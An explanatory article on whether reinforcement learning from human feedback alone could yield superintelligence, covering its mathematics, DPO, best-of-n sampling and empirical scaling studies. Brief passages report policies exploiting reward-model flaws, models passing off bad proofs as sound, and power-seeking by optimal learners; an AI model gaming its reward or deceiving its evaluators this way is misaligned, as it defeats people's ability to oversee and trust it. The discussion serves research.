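# Could reinforcement learning from human feedback alone produce superintelligence?

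## What do RLHF, superintelligence and "by itself" mean?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of the systems' output. OpenAI made it famous by using it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that answers questions, and other large developers soon adopted it. A superintelligence is a hypothetical system far more able than the best human minds at nearly everything. Researchers disagree about whether RLHF could ever produce one without other methods. Part of the disagreement is about facts, such as how well people can judge work that is better than their own. Much of it arises because people take "by itself" to exclude very different things.

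### From text predictor to assistant

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Software breaks the text into tokens, which are chunks of words, and the model predicts the next token from the ones before it (Lambert, 2026, *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*). The model produces a whole passage by adding each new token to the input and predicting again.

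Developers begin by training a neural network on an enormous quantity of text, mostly from the web. At each point in the text, they adjust the network's parameters, the numbers inside it, to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. A base model picks up grammar, facts, programming languages and some ability to reason, because all of these help with prediction, but it tends to continue a prompt rather than just answer it. In an example from Lambert's textbook, the RLHF Book, Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It got the name right, then continued with fragments about Jeb Bush, a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Given the same words, Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that had been through further training, named George W. Bush, gave the dates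 of his two terms and stopped.

The usual next stage is supervised fine-tuning. Developers continue the same next-token training, but only on example conversations with good answers. The model learns what an answer looks like by imitating answers somebody has already written.

Reinforcement learning uses scores instead of examples. It needs a policy, which gives the probability of each possible action in each situation, and a reward, which is a number for how well things went. Lambert illustrates both with a thermostat. The situation is the room's temperature, the action is switching the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first the thermostat switches the heater at random. Over many trials, training makes the actions that led to reward more probable, and the thermostat learns a sensible rule that nobody demonstrated. For a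 language model, the situation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model itself. Because there are no demonstrations to copy, the procedure doesn't confine the policy to what a demonstrator could have done. Any such limit has to come from the score or from what the policy happens to try.

The thermostat's score comes from a thermometer. No instrument measures whether a letter is tactful or an explanation clear, and RLHF puts people in the instrument's place. OpenAI set the standard recipe in 2022 with InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. After supervised fine-tuning it has three steps:

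1. People compare answers. The model produces two or more answers to the same prompt, and a person marks which is better.
2. Developers fit a reward model. This is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model, altered to output a single number, and they train it to give the preferred answer the higher number. It can then score answers that no person has read.
3. Developers train the policy. The language model answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty usually discourages the policy from straying too far from where it started.

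People are less involved in this recipe than the name suggests. During the third step, the policy trains against a network's estimate of what a person would prefer, and people give more feedback only when developers collect a new round of comparisons.

Every serious version of the claim about RLHF "alone" assumes a model already pretrained on a large share of what humanity has written. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) lists pretraining as an optional "Step 0", and for simple control tasks it is optional. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues trained programs to play Atari games from people's choices between short clips of play. Random joystick movements produce some clips that look slightly better than others, so people could choose between them from the start. An untrained language model produces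 gibberish, which gives a judge no reason to prefer one string to another and leaves the reward model nothing to learn. If ten trillion different ten-token strings would pass as sensible, an untrained network choosing evenly among 50,000 tokens would produce one of them about once in 10^34 attempts.

### How high the bar is

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He meant this to cover wisdom and dealing with other people as well as original work in science. Most later writers adapt this definition. Bostrom deliberately left open how anyone would build a superintelligence, so the definition neither favours RLHF nor rules it out.

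Most of the difficulty lies in "practically every field". *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024), a survey of AI's likely near-term effects, rates systems separately on how well they do a task and how many tasks they can do. It rates AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat top professionals at the board game Go in 2016, as superhuman at Go but not competent at anything else, where "competent" means only better than half of people. *The Problem* (2024), a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute warning that superintelligence would probably cause human extinction, reports that AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, went from knowing nothing about Go to beating any human in three days, without seeing any human games. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning isn't inherently limited to human level, but weak evidence about RLHF, because the rules of Go determine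 the winner of every game and no person has to judge a move.

Some recent definitions are stricter than Bostrom's. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, defines superintelligence as a system that outperforms large groups of experts across virtually all tasks. It gives the example of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. It explicitly excludes AlphaGo and the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold. Bostrom compared his superintelligence with individual brains. His standard is lower and therefore the fairer test, because a method that cannot meet it cannot meet the report's standard either.

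Under either definition, a superintelligence would have to master fields that have no automatic check, such as writing poems, legal arguments and letters of condolence. RLHF can be used in these fields, unlike Go-style training, because people can say which of two attempts they prefer. Whether training on such preferences can make a system more capable than the people who hold them is a separate question.

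### Three readings of "by itself"

Two people could agree on every fact about training and still disagree about whether RLHF alone could produce superintelligence, just because they differ on what counts as part of RLHF.

On the narrow reading, a pretrained model's only reward comes from people's comparisons of its outputs. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, imagined training AlphaGo this way, The Decoder reported. People would compare pairs of board positions, and about 100,000 comparisons would train a reward model to mimic their "vibe check". The program would then play for a high score from that model. The reward would not depend on who won. Karpathy used the contrast with the real AlphaGo to argue that RLHF is a stopgap.

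*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) proves a theorem that makes a similar worry precise. Whatever pretrained model developers start from, further training on preferences alone can leave it significantly short of the best achievable result, even with endless, noiseless comparisons, fresh comparisons throughout training and unlimited computing power. This doesn't rule out superintelligence under the narrow reading. The theorem shows only that bad cases exist, and a system could miss the optimum by a wide margin and still outperform every human.

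Under the broad reading, people decide every reward but can consult whatever they like first. For example, a rater choosing between two computer programs might run both, time them, and read another AI model's list of suspected bugs before picking one. She still makes the choice, though much of the information behind it came from machines.

The boundary of this reading is unclear. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes training in which people express their intent through reusable evaluators, objectives, environments and occasional audits rather than individual judgements. If a program's test results set the reward without a person judging them, developers are using a verifiable reward, meaning one that an automatic check computes, and the training is no longer RLHF even on the broad reading. It would technically still count as RLHF if a rater approved whatever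 passed the tests, but the broad reading is interesting where the person's judgement adds something that the instruments lack.

On the indirect reading, RLHF need only produce a system that can build its own more capable successor, by any method. Suppose engineers use RLHF to train an assistant about as good as a human AI researcher, then run thousands of copies to invent better training methods. If one of those methods yields a superintelligence, RLHF led to it, even if nobody ever compared two of the final system's outputs. This idea is mainstream; Genewein and colleagues count recursive improvement, in which AI speeds up AI research, among four possible routes from human-level systems to superintelligence. But pretraining and the chips would deserve as much credit as RLHF. RLHF would also first have to get a system to the level of a competent researcher, and whether it can is disputed.

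### Capability and control

People often confuse the question of whether RLHF can produce a superintelligent system with the question of whether it can keep such a system doing what people want. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) is a much-cited statement on the second question. In it, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, then the company's chief scientist and head of alignment, wrote that RLHF depends on people's ability to supervise AI, and that people will not be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. They concluded that "our current alignment techniques will not scale to superintelligence".

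Sutskever and Leike were asking how to make a superintelligence follow human intent, and they assumed that somebody would build one, possibly within the decade. Out of context, that line looks like a denial that RLHF could produce a superintelligence, but the announcement contains no argument about how capable RLHF can make a model. Parts of their plan resemble the broader readings of "by itself", though their aim was alignment. They proposed using AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems, and building a roughly human-level automated researcher to carry the alignment work forward.

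The two questions can have different answers. Developers might build a superhuman system with other training methods and then find that human ratings no longer steer it, or RLHF might keep a mediocre assistant perfectly obedient. MIRI argues separately that AI ability is not capped at human level and that very capable systems would probably pursue the wrong goals.

Kim, Yi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Research on Superalignment Should Advance Now* that alignment is necessary for reaching superintelligence as well as for surviving it. They distinguish a model's capacity, the knowledge and skill it has, from its capability, how well it actually performs, and they see alignment as the way to close the gap. Their conclusion is partly a matter of definition. They use a single measure of utility that covers both success at tasks and conformity to human values, so any training that improves a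 capable enough model's performance counts as alignment. Yet their diagram of AI's possible paths includes a superintelligence without human values. Their argument still supports a narrower point about capability, that a model may have more knowledge and skill than its performance shows and feedback may help to bring them out.

Still, both questions depend on how well raters can judge a model's work. If raters can't tell which of two proofs is sound, training on their comparisons can't make a model better at proving things, and the comparisons can't reveal when a model is passing off a bad proof as a good one. So research on control often contains evidence about capability, though the two have to be separated first.

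The 2023 survey by Casper and colleagues lists 23 problems with using RLHF to align AI systems and classifies 13 as tractable and 10 as fundamental. A tractable problem is one that better practice could address within RLHF. For instance, raters make careless mistakes, and better working conditions and quality checks would help. Developers could overcome a fundamental problem only by using a method that is no longer a form of RLHF. Casper and colleagues call the distinction soft and describe several of their classifications as borderline.

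A problem can be fundamental in this sense without limiting how capable a system can become. Three of the ten fundamental problems have little to do with capability: one person's values are difficult to represent as a reward, a diverse society's values are impossible to represent with a single reward function, and optimal reinforcement learners tend to seek power, which would be more worrying in a very capable system. Others bear directly on capability, above all the finding that people evaluate difficult work badly even with full information and plenty of time. Casper and colleagues class this as fundamental because solving it would mean no longer using human feedback "in the way that RLHF does". This classification assumes something close to the narrow reading. On the broad reading, a rater who works with an AI critic is still giving human feedback, so the problem becomes an open question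 about how much the critic helps.

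## What does training on human preferences optimise?

However much help a rater has had, she gives the training procedure a choice of one answer over another. The standard mathematics of RLHF starts from a large set of these choices and ends in a one-line formula for the model that training aims at. Much of the argument about how capable RLHF can make a model depends on that formula, and people often draw conclusions from it that it doesn't support.

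### From choices to a score

Raters are noisy. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, cite two early language-model projects in which annotators agreed with each other on only 68% and 72% of comparisons. So the usual starting point is a model of choice that allows for chance, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each answer to a prompt has a hidden score, its reward r, and that the chance of a person preferring answer 1 to answer 2 depends only on the gap between their scores:

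P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. A gap of 0 gives each answer a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the better answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance.

Only differences in reward matter, so adding ten points to every answer to a prompt changes no prediction, and a reward of 0 has no meaning by itself. The difference between two answers' rewards measures how reliably people pick one over the other, which may not match how much better that answer is. A proof with a fatal error that few raters can spot will get nearly the same reward as a sound proof, but a clumsy opening paragraph that everybody dislikes will lower its reward far more.

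Nobody observes these hidden scores, so developers estimate them. They train the reward model to minimise the following loss, averaged over all the comparisons:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

In this line, r is the network's own score and the logarithm is natural. If the network scores the preferred answer one point above the rejected one, its loss on that pair is 0.31. If it scores the preferred answer one point below, the loss is 1.31. Minimising this loss is ordinary maximum likelihood estimation, which selects the network that makes the raters' actual choices most probable. No term in the loss measures whether either answer is correct.

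### The penalised objective and its solution

Korbak and colleagues point out that if a policy is trained to maximise average reward, the best policy puts all its probability on the single top-scoring answer. They call this distribution collapse. It would happen even with a flawless reward model and good exploration, because any probability given to the second-best answer lowers the average.

The penalty for straying from the starting point prevents this. It compares the policy with a reference model, usually the supervised fine-tuned one, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Write p(y) for the policy's probability of answer y and p₀(y) for the reference model's. Then:

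KL = the average of log(p(y)/p₀(y)), over answers drawn from p

The KL divergence is 0 when the two models agree everywhere, and it is infinite if the policy ever produces something to which the reference model gives no probability at all. The full objective is:

maximise (average reward) − β × KL

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety in the policy's outputs. The number β sets how strongly divergence from the reference model is penalised. If β is 0.5, each further unit of divergence is worthwhile only if it raises average reward by at least half a point. The smaller β is, the further the policy can move from the reference model to gain reward. The paper used a default of 0.1, and 0.5 for a summarisation task.

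This objective has an exact solution, which takes a few lines to derive for any one prompt:

1. Put both terms under one average. The policy should maximise the average, over its own answers, of r(y) − β log(p(y)/p₀(y)).
2. Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the two terms combine into −β times the average of log[p(y) / (p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β))].
3. The quantities p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) don't sum to 1, so they are not yet probabilities. Call their sum Z and divide by it. This gives a proper distribution, q.
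4. The objective is now β log Z − β × (the KL divergence of p from q). The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The second is best when the divergence is 0, which happens only if p and q are identical.

So the ideal policy is:

q(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by the exponential of its reward divided by β, then rescales the results to sum to 1. The proof doesn't require the reward to come from people. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) applies the same result to the whole sequence of states an AI agent passes through.

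### Three outputs

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers. A is the usual one, B is somewhat better and less common, and C is excellent and very rare. Their rewards are 0, 1 and 3, so under the Bradley-Terry model people prefer C to B 88% of the time and C to A 95% of the time.

| Output | Reference probability | Reward | Ideal policy, β = 1 | Ideal policy, β = 0.25 | β = 0.25, but judges give C a 0 |
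|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 | 0.767 | 0.040 | 0.142 |
| B | 0.0999 | 1 | 0.231 | 0.241 | 0.858 |
| C | 0.0001 | 3 | 0.0017 | 0.719 | 0.000016 |

At β = 1 the multipliers are 1 for A, 2.7 for B and 20 for C. C is the best answer, but it is so rare to begin with that the ideal policy still gives it only about once in 600 tries. At β = 0.25 the multipliers are 1, 55 and roughly 163,000, and C becomes the usual answer. Lowering β from 1 to 0.25 raises the average reward from 0.24 to 2.4 and the KL divergence from 0.08 to 6.5.

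In the last column, C might be a correct proof by an unfamiliar route. Judges who can't follow it rate it the same as A, but its probability still falls to about a sixth of its starting value because B's share grows. The same β made C dominant when judges recognised its quality, but here lowering β further would reduce C's probability even more.

The formula only multiplies the reference model's probabilities, so an output with probability 0 stays at 0 whatever its reward. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, for this kind of objective, if the reference model gives every output some probability, so does the ideal policy. Outputs with equal rewards also keep their old proportions. In the last column, A is still 9,000 times as likely as C, as it was before training. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues,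 2025) shows that common settings, such as a weak penalty or equal rewards for all correct answers, tend to specify a target that is already concentrated on a few outputs. Training can therefore reduce variety even when the algorithm optimises the objective correctly.

The formula raises predicted approval, which can differ from correctness because the reward model only estimates what people would choose, and because people may choose wrongly. The first gap causes further problems once a policy trains hard against the estimate, but the example would hold even if the reward model in the last column copied the judges perfectly. Karpathy, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison reposted, called the reward "a proxy objective of what looks good to humans".

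### Training as conditioning

The solution has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the strength of the evidence and rescales the result. Korbak and colleagues treat the solution as Bayesian inference, with the reference model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence, and the ideal policy as the posterior. In their example, the reward is the log of the probability that a text is inoffensive. When β is 1, the ideal policy is the reference model's distribution over texts, conditional on the text being inoffensive.

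An editor could reproduce the β = 0.25 column exactly by filtering drafts from the reference model. She would accept every C, about one B in 3,000 and about one A in 163,000, and she would read about 7,200 drafts for each one she kept. The ideal result of this training is therefore a model that produces on the first try what the reference model would have produced after heavy filtering. That could be very useful, but it depends on which drafts the reference model produces and how the editor judges them.

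Korbak and colleagues also argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They say that maximising reward without a divergence term makes the model degenerate, while other methods that minimise a divergence from a target distribution work about as well as RLHF without being equivalent to reinforcement learning. They therefore attribute RLHF's success to the divergence term. This is a persuasive explanation of why models stay fluent and varied, but it explains less well why they improve, since without the reward the posterior would be the same as the prior.

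The Bayesian reading is also idealised. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that training approaches the Bayesian update only as it converges, and that an explicit KL penalty often changes little compared with stopping early at the same divergence. A real network may be unable to represent the posterior. Korbak and colleagues admit that their account didn't explain why, in practice, average reward grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) cites later work that derives this relationship as an upper limit. If that limit holds, doubling the gain in reward takes at least four times the divergence.

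### The same target by other routes

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to aim at the same policy without a separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), runs the solution backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives:

r(y) = β log(q(y)/p₀(y)) + β log Z

Any policy is therefore the ideal policy for some reward, and one can read that reward off its probabilities, except for the awkward term in Z, a sum over every possible answer. But Z is the same for all answers to one prompt, and Bradley-Terry depends only on gaps, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that developers can apply directly to the policy:

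loss = −log σ( β log[p(preferred)/p₀(preferred)] − β log[p(rejected)/p₀(rejected)] )

Each training step makes the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less probable, with the largest changes on pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. The policy does not need to generate answers during training.

Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with RLHF using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then the usual algorithm for it. Their models had up to 6 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards. For summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 judged DPO's output better than human-written summaries about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO's. In a separate test, people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. In writing positive film reviews, a task with a known reward, DPO got more reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO trained on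 the true reward. Both methods optimise the same objective, so these differences reflect how well each one optimised it.

The equivalence is exact only in theory, where comparisons cover everything the ideal policy might produce. With a fixed set of comparisons, the result depends on where the answers came from. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version of DPO that draws a new batch of answers from the updated model in each round and has a judge compare them. Better answers become more common with each batch, so the comparisons become more informative. Under the paper's assumptions, and with large enough batches, the error shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Any method confined to answers from the original model converges much more slowly in the worst case. The reference model stays fixed throughout,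 though, so new answers only help the model reach the same target faster.

An even simpler method involves no training. In best-of-n sampling, the reference model produces n answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. Researchers long gave the KL divergence of this procedure from the reference model as:

log n − (n − 1)/n

This comes to 1.8 for n = 16, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and only 12.8 for n = 1,000,000, because the expression grows with the logarithm of n. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the expression is an upper bound on the divergence and is not always exact. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. As n grows, the procedure picks the better output almost every time, so the true divergence levels off at log 2, about 0.69, while the expression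 keeps growing. The expression is nearly exact when each answer is so improbable that the n samples rarely contain duplicates, which is often true of long text.

With the three outputs, best-of-10,000 returns C about 63% of the time. The expression gives a divergence of 8.2, but the true figure is 6.0. That is close to what the ideal policy achieves at β = 0.25, and *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* reports more generally that best-of-n comes to match the KL-penalised solution in the limit. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) finds that best-of-n is close to the best possible method of sampling and scoring for winning comparisons, but not for maximising expected reward.

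Beirami and colleagues note that, in several experiments by others, best-of-n won more often than reinforcement learning for a given divergence from the original model. If picking the best of many answers from the original model can match or beat RLHF, then a good part of what RLHF achieves in those settings is to produce the kind of answer that would have been picked, without generating many answers each time.

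### What the formula does not prove

Even if RLHF only reweights what the model could already produce, it could still make the model more capable.

A language model rarely gives any string a probability of exactly zero. Its final step, the softmax, turns internal scores into probabilities by exponentiating them, and an exponential is always positive. Unless rounding or sampling settings rule out unlikely tokens, every string within the length limit has some probability, including a proof of any theorem that has a proof that short. "What the model can already produce" therefore covers all text up to that length. AlphaGo Zero's random early play likewise gave every legal move some chance, so reweighting alone was enough to make it superhuman.

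A small β also permits very large shifts, as the multiplier of 163,000 for C shows. To make a rare kind of answer as likely as a common one, the reward gap must be about β times the log of the odds against it, so the required gap grows only with the log of those odds. If the odds against a sound proof are 10^100 to 1, the gap at β = 0.1 has to be 23 points. Under Bradley-Terry, a 23-point gap means that people prefer the better answer by about ten billion to one, and no feasible number of direct comparisons could establish that. A series of intermediate answers, each a point or so better than the last, could establish it with ordinary comparisons, provided that judges can tell each answer from the next throughout the series.

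Developers can also take the tuned model as the new reference and train again with the same rewards. The multipliers then compound, so k rounds at one value of β equal a single round at β/k. In the example at β = 1, the probability of C rises from 0.0001 to 0.0017, 0.024, 0.22 and then 0.72 over four rounds. The penalty therefore limits how far a model moves in one round, but not how far it can move over many. Collecting new comparisons between rounds also lets judges see answers that the first model hardly ever gave and revise what they reward. But judges may repeat the same mistake each time, in which case C becomes less likely with every round.

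Finally, the derivation treats each prompt separately and assumes the policy can be any distribution. A real network uses the same parameters for all prompts, so training on one changes its answers to others, for better or worse. The formula doesn't describe these changes or whether training will ever come across an output as rare as C, so both have to be determined empirically.

A perfect optimiser with a small enough β would still find the outputs that its reward ranks highest. A sceptic about capability therefore has a strong argument in the cases in the table's last column, where the reward itself does not detect C.

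### Is it reinforcement learning at all?

In *RLHF is just barely RL* (2024), Karpathy wrote, "RL is powerful. RLHF is not." Panchenko makes the complaint on more structural grounds in *RLHF without RL*, observing that the environment in RLHF consists of the model itself. A robot learns something about the world when it tries an action and falls over, but a language model that adds a token to a text just gets back the same text with the token added. New data enters only when developers train the reward model.

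*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes two ways to set up the problem. The first treats each token as a separate action. The second treats the whole answer as a single action, which makes the problem a contextual bandit, a simple form of reinforcement learning in which the learner is given a situation, acts once and receives a reward. The second setup loses little when the only reward comes at the end and the environment does nothing but append tokens.

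But other training methods share this structure. *RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) makes the same criticism of training with verifiable rewards, the method behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. It shows that, under the usual assumptions, the method's algorithm reduces to something close to repeated supervised fine-tuning on the model's own answers, which a checker sorts into right and wrong. The simpler procedure did about as well on two sets of arithmetic problems. If being a bandit problem disqualified RLHF, it would also disqualify training with verifiable rewards, RLHF's main rival. Predictable consequences don't disqualify RLHF either. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) lists board games alongside RLHF and reasoning tasks as cases where the result of each action is known in advance. According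 to the paper, language generation lacks a reward, which developers have to construct from human data.

Standard RLHF meets the textbook definition of reinforcement learning and DPO doesn't, though both pursue the same objective, so the label doesn't determine how capable the resulting model will be. Panchenko's point about where information enters is more useful. One choice between two answers carries at most one bit, so the 100,000 comparisons in Karpathy's thought experiment would supply at most 12.5 kilobytes. That could be enough for superhuman Go, since the rules of Go take up even less space. The important difference is that the rules give the right result even for games better than any a person has played, and the comparisons may not.

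## What has human feedback added to language models, and does more of it help?

RLHF has made language models far more useful, but it has had much less effect on which problems they can solve. Adding data or computing power to RLHF has mostly brought diminishing returns. The best-known experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and used models that are now obsolete, but they are still worth knowing as history because they compare similar models with and without RLHF.

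### Answers that people prefer

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained OpenAI models to summarise Reddit posts. They used 64,832 comparisons between summaries, made by hired raters, to train a reward model and then a policy. Raters preferred the summaries of a policy with 1.3 billion parameters to the original posters' own 61% of the time. They preferred those of a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate the posters, 43% of the time. Part of the advantage came from length, since RLHF produced longer summaries. After a correction for length, raters still preferred the summaries of a policy with 6.7 billion parameters to the posters' about 65% of the time.

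InstructGPT extended RLHF from summaries to whatever OpenAI's customers asked for. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reported that raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. On this measure, RLHF together with supervised fine-tuning helped more than making the model over a hundred times larger.

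The small model wasn't necessarily more capable than the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which already had much of the ability it needed but often failed to use it. When the researchers asked GPT-3 in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, it produced more story prompts. When they asked what a list in a piece of code was for, it produced four multiple-choice options, though on repeated tries it answered the question about half the time. Adding a few examples to the prompt to show GPT-3 how to respond to instructions narrowed the gap. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time without these examples and 71% of the time with them.

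After training on human feedback, early versions of InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on two reading-comprehension benchmarks, a test of commonsense sentence completion, and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues reduced these declines by mixing ordinary next-token training into the reinforcement learning, which worked better than strengthening the KL penalty. The model then overtook GPT-3 on sentence completion but still lagged on the other three.

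Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) applied RLHF to seven models of between 13 million and 52 billion parameters in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Small models' average scores on standard tests fell, while the two largest models improved on every test except a trivia quiz. The large models improved when the prompt contained no worked examples, but with a few examples they scored about the same before and after RLHF. This suggests that RLHF mainly taught them to recognise what each question required.

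### Exam scores before and after

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) tests ability more directly. It compares GPT-4's scores on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams before and after RLHF. The average was 73.7% before and 74.0% after. Scores on individual exams changed more, with some rising and others falling. The score on the quantitative section of the GRE, a graduate admissions test, rose from 57.5% to 67.5%, while the SAT maths score fell from 91.4% to 86.2%. Each section has only a few dozen questions, so much of this variation is probably noise.

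Multiple-choice questions suit a base model because it only has to predict a letter. OpenAI found it hard to compare the base and RLHF models fairly on written answers, because the way it collected them probably favoured a model that follows instructions. The exam result is therefore good evidence that RLHF added little knowledge, but weaker evidence about its effect on answers that a model has to write out.

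*GPT-Fathom* (2023), a benchmark study of OpenAI's models, found a similar pattern in the preceding generation. An RLHF model from the GPT-3.5 series did about as well as its base model, or slightly worse, on most benchmarks. Coding was the exception. Supervised fine-tuning and RLHF turned much of the base model's pass@100 (the chance that at least one of 100 attempts at a problem is correct) into pass@1, so the tuned model could solve on its first try problems that the base model might solve once in a hundred.

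That is a large gain for a programmer who wants one working program, but it adds little to the range of problems the model can solve. The distinction between reliability and range matters less for long tasks. If a task has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will succeed about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99% per step, it will succeed 37% of the time. A training method that only made existing skills more reliable could therefore enable a model to complete projects it had almost never completed before.

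### How much of ChatGPT was RLHF?

Within weeks of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, people who worried about AI risk were arguing over whether RLHF had caused its success. Paul Christiano, who had led the 2017 Atari work, wrote in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that RLHF was not yet very important commercially, because training models to imitate good answers (supervised fine-tuning) worked nearly as well. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected that RLHF was approximately the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. Christiano replied that RLHF's advantage over supervised fine-tuning was real but modest. He gave more credit to ChatGPT's conversational design, to how easily the public could try it, and to people not having noticed how much models had already improved.

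The measurements support Christiano on ability. *GPT-Fathom* shows large gains in every category of capability between the GPT-3 series and the later base model, before any RLHF. Habryka has a better case on usefulness. Raters preferred InstructGPT to a supervised model of the same size about 73% of the time, a bigger margin than "nearly as well" suggests.

Neither figure shows what imitation could have achieved with equal effort. Stiennon and colleagues wanted to test this by spending as much on high-quality demonstrations as they had on comparisons, but they couldn't afford it. ChatGPT's popularity is also poor evidence about superintelligence, since a product can attract a hundred million users by being pleasant and easy to use.

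### More prompts, more samples and bigger models

Even if early RLHF added little ability, much more of it might add a lot. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) tested this by training more than 20 models. They used policies and reward models of 9, 32 and 200 billion parameters. They also varied the number of prompts, the number of answers the policy gave to each prompt during training, the reinforcement learning algorithm, and the reward model's training data.

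Sampling more answers per prompt helped most between one answer and four, and the curve flattened after that. The 9-billion-parameter policy averaged 50.7 on five benchmarks before RLHF. With a reward model of the same size and four answers per prompt, the average rose to 52.3. Increasing the number of answers to sixteen raised it to 53.0, but keeping four answers and using a 32-billion-parameter reward model raised it more, to 53.5. The larger reward model with sixteen answers gave 53.6.

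Training on more prompts helped little, and changing the algorithm made hardly any difference. The policy's reward climbed steadily throughout training, but its scores on mathematics and programming benchmarks rose quickly and then levelled off.

Larger policies also gained less. With the 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average improvement on reasoning tasks fell from 4.4% for the smallest policy to 1.9% for the largest. The gains also shrank with a 200-billion-parameter reward model, which suggests that the decline wasn't only due to the reward model being too small relative to the policy. Larger policies start with higher scores and so have less room to improve, which may account for some of the decline.

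Hou and colleagues conclude that RLHF scales less efficiently than pretraining, but they didn't run a pretraining experiment. They relied on earlier research, which had found that larger models and more text bring predictable improvements. About 60% of their reward model's data was mathematics and code labelled for correctness, so their experiment didn't test human preferences alone. Best-of-n sampling with the same reward models also produced considerably larger gains than training did. The reward models could identify better answers than the policy learned to give, so some of the plateau must be due to the training procedure.

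A larger trial at ByteDance had a similar result. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) added 5 million new prompts to an existing set of 1 million and got no improvement. Test scores peaked after about 3,500 training steps and then declined. On roughly 90% of the new prompts, the reward model scored the policy's answers above the reference answers. The researchers read the high-scoring answers and found that many were worse than the references and had exploited flaws in the reward model, an example of overoptimisation. They describe the overall benefit of RLHF as comparable to taking five answers from the supervised model and keeping the one with the highest reward.

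Shen and colleagues got better results by using less of the new data. They kept only the tenth of the new prompts with the lowest reward scores, and they trained on code and mathematics first. Human evaluators' scores for the larger model rose from 64.4 to 67.6. When the researchers kept 20% or 50% of the new prompts, performance fell. Performance on tasks rewarded by automatic verifiers improved throughout the run, but performance on tasks without a known correct answer peaked at about step 2,100.

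In both studies, the extra prompts came with no extra human judgements. More prompts train the policy further to score highly on the same reward model, but this training can't correct the reward model's errors. So these plateaus are strong evidence against scaling up policy training alone, but weaker evidence about what more human feedback would do.

### More judgements

Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the number of comparisons raised their reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. At those rates, gaining ten points by adding comparisons alone would take more than 500 times as many. It would also require raters to agree with each other more than they did, because inconsistent choices limit how accurately a model can predict them.

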